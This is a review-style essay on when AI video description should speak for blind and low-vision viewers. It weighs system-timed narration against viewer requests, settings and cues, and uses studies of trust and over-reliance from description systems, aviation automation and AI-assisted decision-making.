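Another objection is that people who get help without asking may stop taking the initiative. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, found signs of this in a study of 32 people answering general-knowledge questions on a computer. The system measured sweating through electrodes on two fingers and tracked hesitation in mouse movements. When these signals suggested that someone was struggling, the system offered help. People could accept, decline or ignore the offer, and those who accepted selected the words they wanted a language model to explain.

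Each participant answered 20 questions with each of three versions of the system. One version learned from their answers and their responses to earlier offers. If they got a question wrong without an offer of help, for example, it became quicker to offer help the next time. Another version made the opposite adjustments, and the last made random ones.

| | Well-timed | Mistimed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
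| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Missed needs for help | 21% | 44% | 43% |

The number of offers didn't differ significantly between the versions, so the better results probably came from timing. In interviews, 30 participants said the offers didn't disrupt them. Twenty-two liked having the system take the initiative, while three wanted more control. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the share of survey respondents who used optional explanations was often below 10%. This suggests many people don't ask for help even when they can see the question that confuses them.

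But some participants began to depend on the offers. One said of a version that offered less help, "I kept waiting for it". Another was relaxed in one round because he "knew the AI would help me anyway". Liu and colleagues worry that such habits could erode people's independence.

How serious this is for description depends on what the viewer is doing. Someone following a film gains little by taking the initiative, and sighted viewers wait for the next shot too. Waiting is riskier during a task. A cook who has come to expect descriptions may take silence to mean that nothing has changed, when the software has failed to detect that the presenter turned down the heat.

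The study also supports system-initiated delivery less strongly than the participants' enthusiasm suggests. Every version left the final decision to the user, and none required people to ask for help, so the experiment compared good and bad timing of offers rather than system control and user control. The well-timed version also relied on knowing which answers were right, which software describing a video rarely knows.

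The case for system timing is strongest when viewers don't know they are missing something, but sensors would be least useful then. Someone who knows they are confused may sweat or hesitate, but a viewer who doesn't know there is a white cane on the table has no reason to be confused. To catch such omissions, the system has to judge from the picture what is worth mentioning.

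## The case for dividing the decision between viewer and system

Supporters of shared timing want to combine the viewer's knowledge of her own needs with the software's ability to detect silent changes on the screen. The system guarantees some description, and the viewer adds to, limits or approves it.

The viewer and the system can divide the decision in three main ways. The system can narrate on a schedule and answer the viewer's questions in between. The viewer can choose settings before the video starts, such as how often the system should speak, and let the system choose the exact moments. Or the system can play a short sound when there is something to describe, and the viewer can decide whether to hear the description. Researchers have tried both questions and settings with blind viewers, but there is much less evidence on sounds.

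### Narration with questions in between

*NarrationBot and InfoBot* (Ihorn, Narins and colleagues, 2021) describes an early AI system of this kind. NarrationBot produced the scheduled narration. It picked out a clear frame about every six seconds, and an image-captioning model wrote a sentence about each one. For each scene, it kept up to three captions that were typical of the scene but different from each other. It also read out on-screen text. It spoke during a gap in the soundtrack if one was long enough, and otherwise paused the video.

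InfoBot handled requests. It read out a caption for the current frame if the viewer pressed D, and took a spoken question and answered it if the viewer pressed Q. The video stayed paused in both cases.

The captions were crude. One scene's narration began "A dog that is standing in the water" until a human describer revised it to begin "Sassy in her pink bandana, plays in the kiddie pool."

The team asked 26 blind and low-vision people to watch six videos about dog rescues, each about five minutes long and with different support. After each video, participants rated how well they understood it and how much they enjoyed it on a six-point scale. The system also logged how often they used InfoBot.

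| Support | Understanding | Enjoyment | InfoBot requests per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27 | 2.81 | |
| InfoBot only | 2.65 | 3.00 | 23 |
| NarrationBot only | 3.73 | 3.92 | |
| NarrationBot and InfoBot | 4.15 | 4.27 | 23 |
| Human-revised narration only | 4.58 | 4.81 | |
| Human-revised narration and InfoBot | 4.54 | 4.58 | 14 |

Ihorn and colleagues concluded that the two tools helped only when people used them together. Their figures don't fully support this. NarrationBot alone significantly improved understanding, though not enjoyment, and the team reported no test comparing the pair with NarrationBot alone.

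Judging by the averages, each tool seems to have helped about as much with the other as without it. InfoBot raised understanding by 0.38 points for viewers who had nothing else and by 0.42 for viewers who had NarrationBot. NarrationBot added about 1.5 points whether or not viewers had InfoBot. When a human had revised the narration, InfoBot added nothing. Most of the improvement came from the scheduled narration.

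The results also come close to the comparison that *Describe Now* lacked. People with only NarrationBot, who couldn't ask for descriptions, scored more than a point higher for understanding than people with only InfoBot, who had to ask for every one. But timing may not explain the whole difference, because NarrationBot also read out on-screen text and InfoBot answered only 301 of 625 questions correctly. People gain little from asking when about half the answers are wrong, so a newer model might narrow the gap. Participants also rated their own understanding, and those who didn't know they had missed something had no reason to lower their score.

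Only good scheduled narration seems to have reduced the burden of requesting information. Viewers used InfoBot about once every 13 seconds with NarrationBot's unrevised narration, as often as with no narration at all, and about once every 22 seconds with the human-revised version. Use varied widely between people, and a third of those who completed the tutorial never finished the study. The people who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with the software.

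*The Potential of a Visual Dialogue Agent* (Stangl, Ihorn and colleagues, 2023) seems to report the same experiment as the 2021 paper, with matching conditions, scores and number of participants, so it shouldn't count as a replication. It emphasises that automatic narration matched human-revised narration when viewers also had InfoBot. However, "matched" means that the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is weak evidence of equality with only 26 people. The results for understanding without InfoBot also differ between the papers. The 2021 paper reported no significant difference between automatic and human-revised narration, whereas the 2023 paper reported one.

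The later paper adds a close look at one video, in which only 19 of NarrationBot's 39 descriptions were fully accurate. Stangl and colleagues found viewers' requests clustered around gaps in the narration, wrong descriptions and subjects they wanted to know more about. So viewers could sometimes tell where the narration was failing, and used their requests to repair it.

### Questions as a way to improve the narration

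*ADx3* updates this design with newer models and adds human editing. The software produces the base narration by giving a multimodal model the frames from each scene, the transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes. It then shortens the descriptions to fit the gaps and pauses the video only for details it classifies as necessary, such as silent actions. Volunteers, including blind people, can edit the result. A feature called AdaptAD lets viewers press Option and D for a description of the current frame, or Option and Q to ask about it.

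The team gives the example of a documentary in which Jane Goodall describes a forest so vividly that extra narration might spoil it. A viewer who hears something flapping can press the keys to learn that a butterfly has crossed the frame, then ask what kind it is, while another viewer can just listen to Goodall.

Seven accessibility specialists rated narration by three models for ten videos, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 4.41 and 4.56 for neutral language. They did worse at picking out the important details (3.43 to 3.76) and at deciding whether to speak in a gap or pause the video (3.37 to 3.84). This supports giving viewers some of the decision, because the software was weakest at judging what mattered and when to pause for it. But the specialists rated only the base narration. The team demonstrated AdaptAD on a few examples and didn't test it with blind viewers.

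The team also hopes that viewers' questions will reveal what the narration leaves out. One consultant recalled a long video of a baby gorilla in which the describers didn't explain what gorillas look like until very late. A blind quality controller noticed the omission. If many viewers had asked what gorillas look like, the software could have detected it too.

Learning from viewers' questions would work for gorillas because everyone watching knows there is a gorilla. But nobody would have asked about the folded white cane on the pub table, so the software would probably keep leaving it out.

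### Settings chosen in advance

Viewers who ask questions still have to decide when to ask. Letting them set preferences in advance could spare them this. Natalie and colleagues tested the idea with human-written descriptions. A professional prepared 15 scripts for each of six short videos, in three lengths, with either a general focus or an emphasis on activities, people, objects or settings. The work cost about $60 per minute of video.

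Twelve blind and low-vision people watched three videos with the settings and three without. They heard questions about each video before it started, then looked for the answers. They answered 83% of the questions correctly with the settings and 42% without. They also reported less effort with the settings, even though they spent 11 minutes on each minute of video instead of 6.7.

The difference in correct answers probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing. The default script was the shortest, so people who couldn't change it may have had no way to hear some of the answers. Participants also adjusted the settings as they watched rather than fixing them in advance. They made 229 changes over 36 viewings, or more than six per viewing, and no video lasted longer than two minutes. Someone who changes settings this way is using them to ask questions, as one participant did by switching the emphasis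 to "Person" whenever a question was about a person.

Cheema and colleagues studied settings in more ordinary conditions with ViDscribe. A viewer pastes in the address of any YouTube video and can change six settings:

- how often descriptions come (every 8, 15 or 30 seconds)
- how long they are (15 to 100 words)
- what they emphasise (characters, instructions, the environment or a general mix)
- whether they stick to facts or interpret moods and feelings
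- whether they mention colours
- anything else, in the viewer's own words

The software looks for suitable moments much as DescribePro does, but splits any stretch longer than the interval the viewer chose. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google multimodal model, then writes the descriptions. Viewers can also pause to ask questions. Only the frequency setting concerns timing, and it controls how often the system speaks, not exactly when.

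Eight blind people used ViDscribe on five days over a week, watching at least ten minutes of video a day. They chose 81 videos and customised the descriptions for 51 of them. In surveys at the end of each day, they gave customised descriptions higher ratings out of 5:

| | Customised | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| Enjoyment | 3.97 | 3.45 |
| Immersion | 4.06 | 3.72 |

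The team ran no significance tests because there were few participants and the two groups had unequal numbers of ratings. Participants also chose which videos to customise, and someone who bothers to type "Include character names" may already be more interested in the video than someone who leaves the settings alone. The higher ratings are encouraging, but customising may not have caused them.

Participants asked for descriptions that emphasised instructions in 6 of 11 how-to videos and characters in 3 of 5 sports videos. They chose interpretive descriptions for 3 of 5 entertainment videos, but for only 14 of the 51 customised videos overall. Viewers can evidently state some of their needs before a video starts, without having to press a key at the right moment.

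The eight ViDscribe participants asked 66 questions in total while watching, less than one per video, whereas people with both NarrationBot and InfoBot asked about ten in each five-minute video. Better narration may have left less to ask about. But three ViDscribe participants wanted easier keyboard controls, particularly for asking questions, and the software answered using only the current frame and a few around it. Two people had to rewind or rephrase. People may also ask more when testing a tool for researchers than when watching videos of their own choice.

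Some of the questions would have been hard for any describer to anticipate. One participant asked about the colour of a cot in a video because they had received the same cot for Christmas.

### How preferences changed over a week

ViDscribe's participants chose shorter descriptions over the week, with the average length falling from 47.7 words to 33.3. Their choices also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 21.0 words to 10.9. They moved from descriptions every 8 seconds towards every 15 seconds, partly to reduce interruptions and repetition, but only one customised video used the extreme setting of 30 seconds. Four participants said they preferred shorter descriptions, and some complained that the longer ones contained "AI fluff".

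Cheema and colleagues suggest that people learned how much detail to expect and came to prefer shorter descriptions that took less effort to follow. The default length may also partly explain the change. It was 50 words, close to the average at the start of the week, so some participants may have left it alone while they tried other settings. With only eight participants, a change in what they watched could also have affected the average.

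People's first-session choices may not match what they want a few days later. The viewers in *Describe Now* had only one session. If they resembled ViDscribe's participants, their key presses would overstate how much description they would want after a week. Designers therefore shouldn't use first-session choices to fix the amount of description permanently. Viewers wouldn't necessarily like the keys less after a week, because practice might make it easier to decide when to press, and fewer requests would mean fewer interruptions.

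### Who keeps the settings up to date

Changing preferences are a problem for settings too. Someone who set the length on the first day and never changed it could end the week with descriptions much longer than they wanted. Different videos also need different settings, and ViDscribe's participants asked for a way to save theirs. Saving would spare them from re-entering the same choices, but they would still have to notice when one no longer suited them.

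Some people would rather not choose. In Natalie and colleagues' earlier interviews with 15 people, three preferred not to customise because they expected the controls to be complicated. Three worried that they wouldn't know which emphasis to pick. One pointed out that before watching a video, "you don't even know what you want to focus on". Viewers with request keys have a similar problem, but with settings it arises before the video begins.

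Natalie and colleagues suggest good defaults, perhaps based on what earlier viewers of the same video chose. In *Describe Now*, Cheema and colleagues suggest using a viewer's own earlier requests. The software would group descriptions into intervals that matched how often the viewer had pressed the keys, so the viewer could press them less.

Software that copied how often a viewer pressed would reduce the upkeep, but it would talk too much if the viewer pressed often for fear of missing something, and too little if the viewer pressed rarely because pressing is tiring. Neither Natalie and colleagues nor Cheema and colleagues tested these suggestions, so it isn't clear how often such mistakes would happen.

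### A sound that invites a request

Cheema and colleagues proposed sounds or vibrations that would invite viewers to ask for a description. Software would trigger these cues when it detected scene changes, new characters, on-screen text or spoken references to something visible, and viewers could adjust how often they came. The team did not test the idea in *Describe Now*. OmniScribe, a 2022 tool for 360-degree video that Natalie and colleagues mention, also uses vibrations to signal scene changes, but as part of a described video rather than as an invitation to ask for a description.

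Cues are attractive because a mistaken one disrupts viewing little. A 25-word description takes about ten seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, and the *Describe Now* prototype stopped the video for all of it. A viewer can ignore a short tone and keep watching, which might suit someone watching with an impatient friend. A cue could also help with silent events. In the documentary about John, the camera cuts to the white cane, so software that detected scene changes could have played a tone at that point.

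But the software would also have played a tone at every other cut. In a sequence with a cut every four seconds, the viewer would hear 15 tones a minute and would again have to guess which ones mattered. To be useful, the software would have to leave out most of the tones and select the moments that matter, much as a describer does. The viewer would have the final decision only about those moments.

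The viewer would also be deciding with little information. A pilot who consents to a handoff can at least know which task the automation will take over, but a viewer who hears a plain tone doesn't know whether it signals a crucial line of text or a new pair of shoes. Different sounds for text, people and actions would help, though viewers would have to learn them.

Like unprompted descriptions, cues could lead people to trust silence too much. A viewer with only a request key might press it occasionally just in case, but one who is used to cues may stop doing so. If the software then misses something, she could be worse off than with the key alone. Alerts in chess training raise a similar question about what people do when no alert comes. To find out whether cues make video viewers too trusting of silence, researchers would have to measure what viewers miss between cues as well as how they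 respond to them.

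## Does control over timing make people trust the output more?

Viewers who can choose when to hear a description don't always trust it, though designers who offer that choice often hope they will. Viewers in *Describe Now* raised the subject of control themselves and mostly liked having it, but four of the 20 trusted AI descriptions less than human ones.

Pressing a key doesn't make a description more accurate. In that prototype, the model wrote the sentence about chicken wings before anyone pressed anything. Viewers who trust a sentence more because they asked for it may have learned something by asking, such as which kinds of question the software answers badly. Or the feeling of control may have raised their trust without giving them better grounds for it.

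### Eight people and a player called Blue

*Making Videos Accessible for Blind and Low Vision Users* (Olmos, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim among studies of description systems that control builds trust. The team, mostly from Google, built a video player around Gemini 1.5, an older Google multimodal model. The software describes the whole video in advance, and the player pauses at key points to read the descriptions aloud. Viewers can also press the space bar and speak to an agent named Blue. They can ask about the current scene, an earlier one or something outside the video, such as the price of a speaker, and can request more or less detail or a jump to another scene. The system and the viewer therefore share control over timing, since the narration runs by itself and viewers add their own requests.

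Before the main study, the team held 18 design sessions with 15 blind and low-vision people and concluded that participants wanted "personal agency" over what they watched. They could have that agency without starting everything themselves. One blind participant liked that the system seemed to "go through the effort of getting some information for you".

Eight people then came to a lab in Seattle for 65 minutes each. Four were blind, three had low vision and one was sighted. They chose from a list of 11 videos, including a Prada fashion show and a recipe for a cactus breakfast, and usually watched the first two or three minutes. They watched each video first as published, then with AI descriptions, and finally with both the descriptions and Blue.

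Seven of the eight participants were more satisfied with Blue than without it, and the other was equally satisfied. One, whose sight was getting worse, said that "blue's right there to help me see with my ears". Several said they would now try watching more online video. All eight liked having descriptions start automatically, as long as they could easily turn them off, so an off switch may give people much of the control they want.

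The evidence about trust is weaker. Olmos and colleagues reported no trust ratings, and they based their conclusion that conversation fosters trust on what people said in the sessions. One participant explained trusting Blue highly by saying, "this is not content that is crucial for me. It's just a taco." The participant would have cared more about accuracy for something more important. That explanation concerns how much a mistake would matter and does not involve control.

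The moderator also asked participants directly about their sense of empowerment, so their remarks about agency are weaker evidence than the unprompted ones in *Describe Now*.

### Why everyone used Blue last

Olmos and colleagues kept the order fixed because, when they randomised it in a pilot, participants spent the discussion asking why a feature had disappeared. A fixed order kept participants talking about the new features, which is sensible in an interview study, but it means the results can't show that Blue caused the improvement.

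By the time participants used Blue, they had already watched the same video twice, once with descriptions. They knew roughly what happened in it and were used to the lab. They could probably also guess that the researchers were most interested in the last version. Any of these could have made them more satisfied. If half the participants had started with Blue, the researchers could have checked whether it still got higher satisfaction ratings.

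Even a random order would leave another problem, because Blue gave people more information as well as more control. Someone who asks for the brand of a speaker and gets the right answer learns something the narration left out. They may trust the player more because it was useful, and might have trusted it just as much if the narration had mentioned the brand unprompted.

### Repairing trust after a mistake

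Wrong answers and omissions disappointed participants, but they felt that a conversation about the system's accuracy could make up for this. One wondered what would change if a user told Blue "that's not the answer I was looking for". Olmos and colleagues conclude that such conversations can repair trust, but they didn't measure trust before and after a conversation, so their conclusion is mostly a view about what a better system could do.

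In their earlier tests of a prototype, some participants did try to get answers corrected or clarified. A participant with low vision could see that an answer was wrong and told the software so. Its reply acknowledged the mistake and gave another answer, which was also wrong. The participant said "the system must be broken" and carried on with the video. In another session, a blind participant suspected that an answer was inaccurate, asked for clarification, received it and moved on, with no way to check whether it was right.

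These two cases suggest that repaired trust isn't always a good sign. The participant with low vision stopped believing the software for a good reason. The blind participant might have accepted any clarification that sounded plausible. An apology and a confident second answer can restore trust even if that answer is wrong.

Having to ask can also lead people to blame themselves. One participant felt nervous that the wrong wording would keep them from getting the answer they needed, and some didn't try again after an unsatisfactory reply. Olmos and colleagues suspect that speech recognition errors caused a few of the wrong answers. If users blame their own phrasing for such failures, they may keep trusting the software after errors that should have lowered their trust.

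### Pilots who could refuse a handoff

We have to turn from description to aviation for an experiment that deliberately varied control. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots used a desktop simulator that gave them four jobs at once: responding to warning lights, retuning a radio when they heard their call sign, keeping a drifting circle on a target and holding two fuel tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of these jobs.

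Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, and the team varied the order between pilots. The sessions combined two kinds of handoff with two kinds of display:

- In *voluntary* sessions, the software suggested handing over a job by turning a switch red, and the pilot decided whether to do it. A green switch suggested taking a job back.
- In *forced* sessions, the software made these changes by itself, and the pilot couldn't reverse them.
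- A *transparent* display had an extra panel with the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds that led to a handoff.
- An *opaque* display had only the switches.

The software chose the moment for a handoff in both the voluntary and the forced sessions. It estimated workload from the tasks the pilot was facing and acted when the estimate crossed a threshold. The voluntary sessions therefore resemble systems with shared timing, such as one that plays a tone when a description is ready. The forced sessions resemble narration that a viewer can't turn off. No session worked like a request key, which leaves the user to notice when they need help.

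Vogl and colleagues combined several measures of trust and adjusted for how much each pilot tended to trust automation in general. The kind of handoff had a clear effect on the combined measure (p = .002, partial eta squared = .34), but the kind of display had no clear effect (p = .098). If the handoff made no difference, an effect at least as large as the one observed would appear in about 2 of 1,000 such experiments.

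Partial eta squared is a measure of the size of an effect. It takes the variation in scores that goes with the handoff and divides it by that variation plus the unexplained variation:

partial eta squared = handoff variation ÷ (handoff variation + unexplained variation)

We can also calculate the effect size from the F statistic, 12.10, and the 23 degrees of freedom for the unexplained variation: 12.10 ÷ (12.10 + 23) = 0.34. Once we set aside the pilots' overall differences and the effects of the display, the handoff accounts for about a third of the remaining variation in trust. Researchers usually call an effect size above 0.14 large. An effect size of 0.34 doesn't mean that voluntary handoffs raised trust by 34%, or that a third of the pilots trusted the software more.

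### What the pilots' trust score measured

The combined measure hides a lot. Averaging the published figures over the two displays gives these results for its components, with p-values corrected for the number of tests:

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the automation's performance, out of 7 | 3.95 | 4.19 | .404 |
| Rating of own understanding of it, out of 7 | 5.06 | 5.08 | .886 |
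| Share of time using automation | 10% | 12% | .475 |
| Gaze on the fuel job while automated | 26% | 13% | .049 |
| Gaze on the radio job while automated | 17% | 12% | .101 |
| Gaze on the warning lights while automated | 6% | 3% | .153 |
| Gaze on the drifting circle while automated | 12% | 10% | .638 |

Only the pilots' gaze on the fuel job differed significantly, and their ratings barely changed. Vogl and colleagues treat less looking as a sign of more trust, and argue that behaviour reveals doubts that don't show up in ratings. That is reasonable, since people can say they trust a machine and still keep checking it.

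But pilots may also have looked at the fuel job to find out who was doing it. In forced sessions, the software could take or return a job without the pilot's approval. On questions testing their understanding of the situation, such as which jobs had been automated, pilots scored 0.64 out of 1 in forced sessions and 0.84 in voluntary ones. Pilots who had lost track of which jobs were theirs would have had good reason to check, even if they thought the automation was excellent.

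Vogl and colleagues measured reliance as the share of time that automation was on, but in forced sessions the software controlled when it was on, so the figure can't show what the pilots would have chosen. The measure also doesn't separate use when the automation was doing well from use when it was doing badly, so it can't reveal over-reliance.

Pilots scored about 69 on the radio job when handoffs were voluntary and 44 when they were forced, perhaps because pilots with a choice could hand over the radio when they most needed to. The choice to accept or refuse a handoff can evidently help people even if it doesn't change how they rate the machine.

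Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display's extra panel raised workload (p = .002, partial eta squared = .35), and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs. Their averages are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Only two workload measures differed significantly between the displays. With the transparent display, pilots did slightly better on the warning lights (67 against 65) and had a higher multitasking score (0.80 against 0.63). After each session, pilots rated their workload almost the same for both displays, at 61 out of 100. It would be premature to conclude from this experiment that explanations burden people, let alone blind people listening to a video.

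The results on handoffs apply only loosely to description. A pilot hands over a job and can glance at it to see how the software is doing, whereas a blind viewer receives information and often can't check it at all. If a viewer stopped checking descriptions because she had agreed to hear them, we would also want to know how often they were wrong. The Army team set the automation to score about 80% on three of the jobs and 85% on the circle in every session. They call the pilots' reduced looking "calibrated", but because the accuracy never changed, the experiment can't show whether trust would have fallen if the automation had got worse.

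### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Researchers in aviation and industry have argued for decades about who should change the level of automation. With *adaptable* automation, the operator changes it. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time. With *adaptive* automation, the system changes its own level, usually in response to events or the operator's workload. A request key is close to adaptable automation, and software that chooses when to narrate is closer to adaptive. The Army's voluntary handoffs fall in between, because the software proposed each change and the pilot approved it.

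Calhoun's *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) puts adaptable automation, which operators adjust themselves, at the forefront of teamwork between people and machines. This makes sense because operators who make a change themselves know that it has happened, and they may know things about their own needs that no sensor detects. Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) adds that fixed automation can erode people's skills and sense of autonomy. The researchers it describes found that adaptable automation could avoid this without hurting controllers' performance or adding to their workload.

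One of those researchers, Rieth, says that people are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy when automation makes decisions instead of only supplying information. This could weaken the argument for request keys, because a description only supplies information. But somebody has to decide what to leave out, as the describer did with the white cane on the pub table.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined the results of experiments on industrial and similar work from 2000 to 2025, and also found support for adaptive automation. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Patterns of trust were healthier when the system changed in response to events or to the person's state. If the same is true of description, viewers might come to trust narration they didn't ask for, provided it came at moments that made sense to them. However, a low-vision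 participant in the Google study was irked when Blue described what a man was doing before he did it.

Direct comparisons don't show that people trust adaptable automation more than adaptive automation. In one simulation of an industrial process, 36 people used either adaptable automation or one of two adaptive kinds. None of the three led to clearly better performance. People with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident in themselves. Self-confidence is different from trust in the machine, though, and an operator who feels more capable may see less need for its help.

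### Controls that please without improving anything

Users can like having a control even when it does nothing useful. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied settings for a social media feed, where it is hard to judge whether a setting is working. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. The viewer who worried about phrasing a question exactly right for Blue was doing something similar.

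Satisfaction with a feed is different from trust in a description, and a request key does have an effect because it produces a description. But viewers who can't see the picture, like those users, often can't tell how well the control worked. If they press a key and hear a fluent sentence about the right subject, they may feel that their choice helped even when the software described the wrong frame. Higher ratings for a system with controls, such as those ViDscribe's participants gave to customised descriptions, therefore don't prove that the controls improved the descriptions.

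*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied something closer to trust. Participants in a forecasting task could choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that was imperfect but more accurate than they were. They were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

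The extra trust was useful in this experiment because the algorithm was the better forecaster, so people who used it made better predictions. The same could happen with description if viewers were rejecting mostly accurate descriptions and a little control persuaded them to listen. But the experiment also suggests that a designer could easily win trust for a poor system, since people seemed to want some say in the result and didn't much mind how little. They also had a different kind of control, because they could correct a forecast that looked too high, whereas a viewer who presses a key chooses when to hear a description but can't change its content.

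People also don't always use their control well. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) had students detect brief lines on a screen and brief tones in headphones, with help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. In one experiment, 36 students could switch between four levels of help whenever they liked. In another, 32 had to stay at a level the researchers assigned.

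Thropp and colleagues scored performance with a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which is higher when people are better at telling targets from non-targets:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. Students with a fixed level scored 2.84 on tones and 1.37 on lines, while students who could choose their level scored 2.16 on tones and 1.14 on lines.

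The researchers suggest that choosing took effort, that some students didn't notice when they needed more help, and that some preferred a less effective way of working. They conclude that the control people want may not match what they need. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because it is between two separate experiments and the students with a choice could turn the help off altogether. Those students' averages also seem to include answers they gave before seeing the machine's suggestion.

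The results within the fixed group are more reliable. Students had a higher d′ when the machine answered and they could veto it (2.27) than when they answered first and then saw its suggestion (1.77). But a machine that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of non-targets has a d′ of about 2.56, so on average the students with a veto would have done better never to use it. A blind viewer deciding when to ask for a description has a different task, and there may be no machine that does it correctly 90% of the time. Still, the students saw or heard every target they judged, which a blind viewer often can't do.

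Choosing how much explanation to receive doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about how it worked. Letting them choose the amount brought no further improvement over a fixed setting.

### Does the extra trust follow accuracy?

Trust is useful to the extent that it rises when a system is accurate and falls when it isn't. In *System Reliability, Performance and Trust in Adaptable Automation*, Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer (2016) tested whether trust does this with 39 people who ran a simulated industrial process and could choose freely among five levels of automation. The automation worked perfectly in training. Afterwards its reliability was 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group.

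People with less reliable automation trusted it less, so having control didn't stop them from noticing its failures. But they didn't rely on it any less. Because the study had no group without control, we can't tell whether control made trust more or less sensitive to errors.

An experiment could test whether control over timing increases trust by giving one group of viewers a key to request descriptions and playing the same descriptions to another group on a schedule. The researchers would also need to vary accuracy, so half of each group would hear descriptions that were 95% correct and half would hear ones that were 70% correct. Suppose viewers with the schedule rated their trust at an average of 5 out of 7 for the better descriptions and 3 for the worse ones. If viewers with the key gave average ratings of 6 and 4, control would have raised trust but left it just as sensitive to errors.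 If they gave 6 and 6, control would have raised trust and made it insensitive to the difference in accuracy.

Chavaillaz and colleagues' participants could watch the process and see when the automation failed, which many blind viewers would be unable to do in a study of automated description. Viewers' ratings can reflect only the errors they notice, whether they pressed a key for a description or the software chose when to give one.

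## Does having to ask reduce over-reliance?

A request key might make people more careful about wrong descriptions even if it doesn't change how much they say they trust the system. Suppose a viewer hears "do it like this", guesses that the presenter is folding the dough, and presses the key to find out. She has a guess to compare with the description. If the voice describes someone pouring soy sauce, she may suspect that the software has processed the wrong frame. With automatic narration, she might hear the same sentence before making a guess, and accept it.

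Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a version of this idea on another kind of AI advice. Drawing on the theory that people think either quickly, using rules of thumb, or slowly and analytically, they argue that people rarely analyse each piece of AI advice and instead follow or ignore it based on a general impression of the AI's competence. Interrupting people as they make a decision might get them to think harder. Researchers call such interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors use some of them, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues expected a button for requesting advice to act as a mild cognitive forcing function, because people would engage with advice they had asked for.

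Having to ask could also increase over-reliance. People tend to ask when they are unsure, which leaves them little basis for rejecting the answer. Buçinca and colleagues mention evidence that people resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their own view. If so, people would resist advice less when they had asked for it, which is a disadvantage when the advice is wrong.

### Taking the carbohydrates off a plate

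The experiment had 199 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs. They looked at pictures of meals and had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options.

The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. For example, given a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, it might have missed the rice and suggested replacing the broccoli.

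Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in one version with a warning when the AI was uncertain. The remaining designs were meant to force people to think:

- *On demand:* participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- *Update:* participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- *Wait:* participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and got the advice after 30 seconds.

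Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored questions for each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and compared them with the two that showed advice at once. These are the results for the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
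| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The drop from 64% to 48% was statistically significant (p = .003). When the team counted the whole decision, including the replacement, the drop was from 30% to 26% and wasn't significant.

Only one of the three designs involved asking, so this result doesn't show that asking reduces over-reliance. Most of the improvement might have come from making people answer first. The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, but the analysis covered only 663 decisions in which the AI was wrong, or about 130 for each design if they were evenly divided, so the team could easily have missed a difference. Even so, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 experiment as showing that on-demand advice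 reduces over-reliance.

On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it did best, choosing the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

People who used the forcing designs did much better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, so they probably did a little worse when it was right. From the averages in the table, we estimate that they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. Some of the reduction in over-reliance may therefore have come from people following the AI less in general, rather than from detecting its mistakes.

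The task also differs from description because participants could see the meal, so anyone who stopped to think could notice the rice. A blind viewer who stops to think about a description of dumplings can check it only against the soundtrack and her own knowledge of cooking.

### Asking less or accepting less

The over-reliance figures count every question on which the AI was wrong, including any where a participant never clicked the button. A low figure can therefore mean that people judged the advice more carefully, or just that fewer of them saw it. We can separate the two:

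over-reliance per task = share who ask × share of askers who accept wrong advice

Suppose the on-demand design alone had also produced the pooled figure of 48%, and that 70% of people clicked the button. (The 70% is invented, since the pooled results don't show how often people clicked.) Then 69% of the people who clicked would have accepted the wrong advice (0.70 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48), compared with 64% when it appeared automatically. The people who asked would have been less critical, and over-reliance would have fallen only because the other 30% never saw the advice.

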